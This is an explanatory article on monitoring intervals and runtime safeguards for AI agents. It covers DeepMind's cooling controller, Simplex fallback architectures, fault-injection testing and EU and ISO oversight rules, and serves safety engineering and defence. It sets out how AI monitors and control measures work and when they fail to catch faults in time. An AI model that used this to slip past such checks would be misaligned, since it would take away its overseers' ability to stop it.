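| Cooling: the chillers stop | 1.5 °C a minute; 15 °C of room; response 4 min; three readings | 2 min | Near zero | 30 s |
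| Cooling: a sensor drifts | One fault per 1,000 h; $1 of wasted energy per hour; $200 per calibration | None | 26 days | 4 weeks |

The figures for the laboratory and the server room are illustrative, and a real site has to measure its own. The engineer can round the lowest-cost intervals to fit a work rota, because small deviations hardly affect the cost. The engineer should only round safety limits down.

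The last two steps of the procedure add protections that don't depend on a fixed interval:

| Agent | Before an act that nobody can undo in time | Against brief acts | Against gradual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Confirm the shelf, then look for people just before the gripper opens | Speed limit on the elbow; recorders for peak speed and force | Running total of grip slip; comparison with the approved route |
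| Laboratory agent | Confirm the reagent, the amount and the mixture's temperature | Small reservoir that limits each dose | Record of what each waste bottle has held |
| Cooling controller | Confirm that another chiller is running before stopping one | Minimum running time, enforced by the local controls | Comparison of sensors that should agree |

If the mixture can safely absorb 20 ml of a reagent at once, a pump that draws from a 20 ml reservoir cannot overdose the mixture between two checks, provided that refilling the reservoir is a separate, checked step. Limiting the dose this way requires no timing calculation.

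Stopping a chiller can be irreversible with respect to overheating, even if the chiller can be restarted later. Suppose it cannot restart for 15 minutes, and the room overheats after ten minutes without cooling. If it was the only chiller running, the room will overheat before it can restart.

### DeepMind's cooling system

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. Its 2016 predecessor only made recommendations, which operators found took too much work to carry out. Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors. It used neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use, then chose those that would save the most energy within its safety constraints.

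The five minutes are the time between calls to the AI model. That would be too slow for a safety check in the server room above. Waiting for one reading and then starting the backup would take up to nine of the ten available minutes, and waiting for three readings first would take up to 19.

The system instead had eight safeguards around the model. It discarded actions with low-confidence predictions and tested the rest against the operators' constraints. The data centre's local control system tested the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Other safeguards monitored the system continuously and kept the cloud and the site in constant communication. If the AI system violated a constraint, control switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional rules were available as a backup, and operators could take over at any time.

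This arrangement is sensible because the local system can still reject a bad instruction when the model is wrong. But Gamble and Gao give no interval for the continuous monitoring and no time for the switch to the backup, so an outsider cannot test the schedule against the timing condition.

They reported average energy savings of about 30% compared with past performance. Later studies report smaller savings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar system at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The AI system and the existing rules controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months, and the AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.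 For data centres, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% at a working site in 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

Luo and colleagues' system also worked in five-minute steps and had to decide within one minute of receiving data. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee the action constraints by discarding forbidden actions, but meeting the sensor constraints depended on its predictions. Both the AI system and the old rules sometimes broke the sensor constraints, partly because the engineers had set some of them too tightly.

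The effects of its possible actions lasted for very different lengths of time. A change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, while the order in which the chillers took turns could change only every few weeks. The researchers left decisions about this order out of the experiment because their timescale was too different from the others.

The buildings' existing sensors also provided a simple test for drift. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the shared pipe measure nearly the same water. The researchers found that the two readings drifted apart, then jumped back together when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. A monitor could compare the readings whenever a single chiller is running and call a technician only when the difference grows.

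### Why one agent needs several monitors

A motor drive can compare a speed with a limit a thousand times a second, but it cannot tell whether a crate belongs on a shelf. A vision-language model may be able to, but it takes too long to stop a collision. The warehouse robot therefore needs monitors at several speeds:

| When it checks | Monitor | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1 ms | Motor drives and interlocks | Excessive speed or force; jaws opening under load |
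| Every 0.05 s | Laser scanner and braking program | Collisions |
| Every 5 s | Program that reads the joint sensors | A loose arm |
| Before each release | Vision-language model, then a fast sensor | The wrong shelf; a person below |
| After each lift | Running total of slip | A gripper that is slowly loosening |
| Every hour | Employee | Misread labels |
| Every week | Safety audit | Broken safeguards and blind spots |

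Each slower monitor depends on the faster ones to keep the robot safe until its own check is finished. If the vision-language model needs several seconds to approve a release, the interlock has to keep the jaws shut until the approval arrives.

The weekly audit checks the other monitors. An engineer tests the bumper switch, stages a few faults, reviews the alarms and compares the robot's route with the approved one. Testing the switch weekly instead of yearly cuts its average probability of failure on demand from 2.5% to about 0.05%.

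*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends giving every function its own update rate, limits of authority, maximum data age, monitor and fallback. It also recommends preventing the model in charge of the task from overriding local protection against collisions and excessive force.

### Letting a simple controller take over

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to arrange such protection, which is also called runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026) credits it to Sha's 2001 work. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but isn't proven safe, a simple backup controller with verified behaviour, and a decision module that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up to avoid hitting the ground.

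*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching rule much like Singletary and colleagues' test for a backup plan. The complex controller may act for one more interval only if the machine would stay safe during that interval and under the backup afterwards. The rule works only if the decision module and the backup both run correctly in every cycle.

The backup should also work differently from the controller it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate systems can share the same design faults. If two copies of a neural network both mistake a glass door for open space, switching from one to the other does not correct the error.

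*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Every 0.05 s, the decision module predicted where the robot would be after a set time, called the lookahead. If neither of two simple path-following controllers could safely recover the robot from there, the module took control away from the main controller.

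In simulations that used the same equations as the design, a lookahead of one step was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m in 4,000 runs with injected faults. On the real robot, it was nowhere near enough. These are the combined results for three set-ups (each backup alone and both together) on circles of three sizes:

| Lookahead (s) | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation (m) |
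|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The design equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the motors' delay, so the real robot strayed further before the backup could correct it. A longer lookahead made the module switch earlier. The best result was no violations in 70 interventions, but the true rate could still be as high as 4%, at 95% confidence.

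The researchers then used Simplex to supervise a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. With a lookahead of 0.6 s, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path in three runs on an urban track. The researchers excluded the start and end from this analysis.

*GURU* extends this design to a hierarchy of agents, with a rules engine as the decision module. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. Defining the safe region may be the hardest part for these systems, because a condition like "nothing in this flask will react dangerously" is harder to calculate than "within 1 m of the path".

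### Testing the schedule

The tests should begin where mistakes do little harm. *LC-Opt* (2025), which provides a simulator for liquid cooling in data centres, sets out four stages: simulation, a small physical test rig, "shadow mode" and limited control of non-critical equipment under supervision. In shadow mode, the AI system receives live data and makes decisions, but the software only records them and does not carry them out. This stage can show how often a monitor would raise false alarms, but it does not test whether the machine stops in time.

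To measure the wait between a fault and the next check, the engineer has to cause faults at random moments in the monitor's cycle. If a test script always loosened the robot's joint just before the check that runs every 5 s, it would record almost no wait, although the real wait can be 5 s. Random timing gives the right average, 2.5 s, but only a tenth of the faults then start in the half-second after a check, when the wait is longest, so the engineer should deliberately add more faults in that half-second.

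A test should measure the time from the start of the fault until the agent is in its safe state. A monitor's log usually starts at the first bad reading or the alarm, so it leaves out part of the delay. In the overheating reaction, the log might show a 2-minute response even though the cooling failed more than 2 minutes before the alarm. An independent camera or temperature recorder can capture the whole sequence.

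The slowest cases matter more than the average. Jäger and colleagues' decision module took 0.028 ms on average, but 4.13 ms in the slowest of 81,749 cycles, almost 150 times as long. That still fitted easily into the robot's 50 ms cycle. A neural network that took 50 ms on average, with the same ratio of slowest to average time, would occasionally take more than 7 s. The engineer should look for such delays under the worst conditions the schedule allows for.

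The engineer should also count tasks that succeeded unsafely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* separates four outcomes: safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure. A robot that delivers its crate after brushing past someone at full speed is an unsafe success.

Another test is to cut the connection between the agent and its monitor at different points in the task. Suppose the cooling controller runs in the cloud and sends instructions every five minutes, and the local system takes over after two are missed. The room's ten minutes would be gone before the backup started. If the cloud also sends a short signal every 10 s and the local system takes over after three missed signals, the backup starts within about 30 s. Instructions should also expire, so that the site does not carry out an old one when the connection returns.

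These test results apply only to the machine and settings the engineer tested. If the operator raised the warehouse robot's speed near people from 0.5 to 0.7 m/s, the time available to detect a person would fall from 0.19 s to 0.06 s, which is too short for three readings at 0.05 s intervals. Any change that requires a new calculation also requires repeating the affected tests.

### Signs that an interval is wrong

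Once the agent is at work, its records can show whether the interval still suits it:

| What the records show | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Recorders capture peaks in speed or force that no check observed | Too long for brief acts |
| The distance to a hazard shrinks by more than the safety margin between checks | Too long |
| The time to spare after each stop keeps getting shorter | Too long, or the response is slowing down |
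| Checks find damage more often than developing faults | Too long |
| Checks start late or wait in a queue | Too short for the computer |
| False alarms keep the robot standing still for much of the shift | Too short, or the monitor acts on too few readings |
| People approve requests within a second | Too many requests for careful review |

For faults that cost only money, the share of checks that find a fault helps test the assumed failure rate. If the label scanner fails once every 50 hours, an employee who checks it every hour should find it broken about once in 50 checks. If the employee finds it broken once in ten checks, the failure rate is about five times as high as the engineer assumed, and the best interval is 27 minutes.

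Checks for serious hazards should stay frequent even if they rarely find anything. A laser scanner that hasn't had to stop the robot for anyone in a year should keep checking just as often, because someone may still walk into the aisle.

### What the rules require

The EU's main rules for AI and machinery describe what oversight must achieve, but they set no general interval for checking an AI agent and leave the timing to the manufacturer.

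Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems classified as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The overseer must be able to override the system's output or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, according to *Article 14 human oversight*. An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds built-in limits that the system cannot override and guidance for people on when and how to intervene. The Act does not require a timing calculation, but a provider has good reason to document one, because a stop button that nobody can reach in time would hardly make oversight effective.

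These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain EU safety laws. Under the same regulation, Article 14 will not apply directly to a warehouse robot that falls under the EU Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

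The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Machines whose behaviour can evolve must stay within their defined task and movement space, and autonomous mobile machines need, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely. EUROGIP's *Machinery regulation 2023 1230 what the digital omnibus on AI changes* notes that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the regulation, but its essential safety requirements still apply in full.

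A cooling controller may fall outside the high-risk rules of the amended AI Act, because software that only optimises performance does not have a safety function under the Act. The controller can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Independent local protection may therefore affect its legal status as well as its safety.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues) reported in April 2026 that the European standard on human oversight was still a working draft and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The weekly audit can help by repeating the same staged tests and recording any change in the results.

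ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robots in one part and their installation and use in another. It deals with protective stops, speed limits and the reliability of safety functions, but sets no general interval for checking an AI model's decisions. A related standard for machine controls, ISO 13849-1, has a numerical rule for some single-channel safety circuits. The circuit must test itself at least 100 times as often as it is expected to be needed, or test itself when it is needed and still make the machine safe before harm occurs. That rule covers faults in the safety circuit, so the interval for checking the agent still has to be based on the hazards.
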